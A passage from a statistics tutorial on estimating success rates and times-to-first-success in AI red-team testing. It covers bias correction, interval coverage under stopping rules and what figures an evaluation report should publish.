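An estimated coverage near 95% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 datasets and 0.2 with 10,000. If the analysis includes a bootstrap with 1,000 refits, 1,000 datasets require a million fits for each combination. A first pass with fewer refits can show which combinations need more.

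Exact formulas can replace the simulation for the attack times. The next table covers the earlier case of an exponential model fitted to gamma-distributed times. Bias is a percentage of the true rate, here one over the mean time, and MSE is relative to the square of that rate.

| True shape | Bias, MLE | Bias, Cox-Snell | MSE, MLE | MSE, Cox-Snell | Coverage of the "exact" interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
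| 0.5 | +67% | +33% | 6.00 | 3.67 | 83% |
| 1 | +25% | 0% | 0.58 | 0.33 | 95% |
| 2 | +11% | −11% | 0.17 | 0.11 | 99% |

The correction lowers the MSE in all three cases, so it is worth using even if the shape is uncertain. But the interval misses the true rate 17% of the time when a few attacks take far longer than the rest, as with a shape of 0.5, and correcting the estimate does not fix this.

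*CELEUS* (2026) gives a good example of checking coverage under the stopping rule actually used. Its method keeps sampling until the interval is narrow enough, and its experiments measured coverage when the width reached 0.05. The intervals missed the true value less than 5% of the time on every dataset. The paper notes that this doesn't establish coverage at every earlier round, so an evaluator who uses a different stopping rule needs to check coverage under that rule.

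### What to publish

Readers should be able to undo a correction or replace it with a better one. A report on the attack times could state:

- the raw data: 1, 2, 3, 6 and 18 hours, from five testers who each stopped at their first success
- the uncorrected rate, 0.167 per hour, and the corrected rate, 0.133, with the name of the correction
- the 95% interval, 0.054 to 0.341, and the model behind it
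- the number of clusters, here five testers, and anything they shared, such as prompt templates
- the results of the simulation check, including any assumption under which the coverage was poor

For success counts, Kaur's reporting template includes the exact number of trials and events in the same unit, the number of responses per prompt, and ρ or an upper limit on it. These are simple to provide but rarely reported. Across nine public documents about frontier AI systems, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and denominator, and no harm rate with the information about dependence needed to interpret it.
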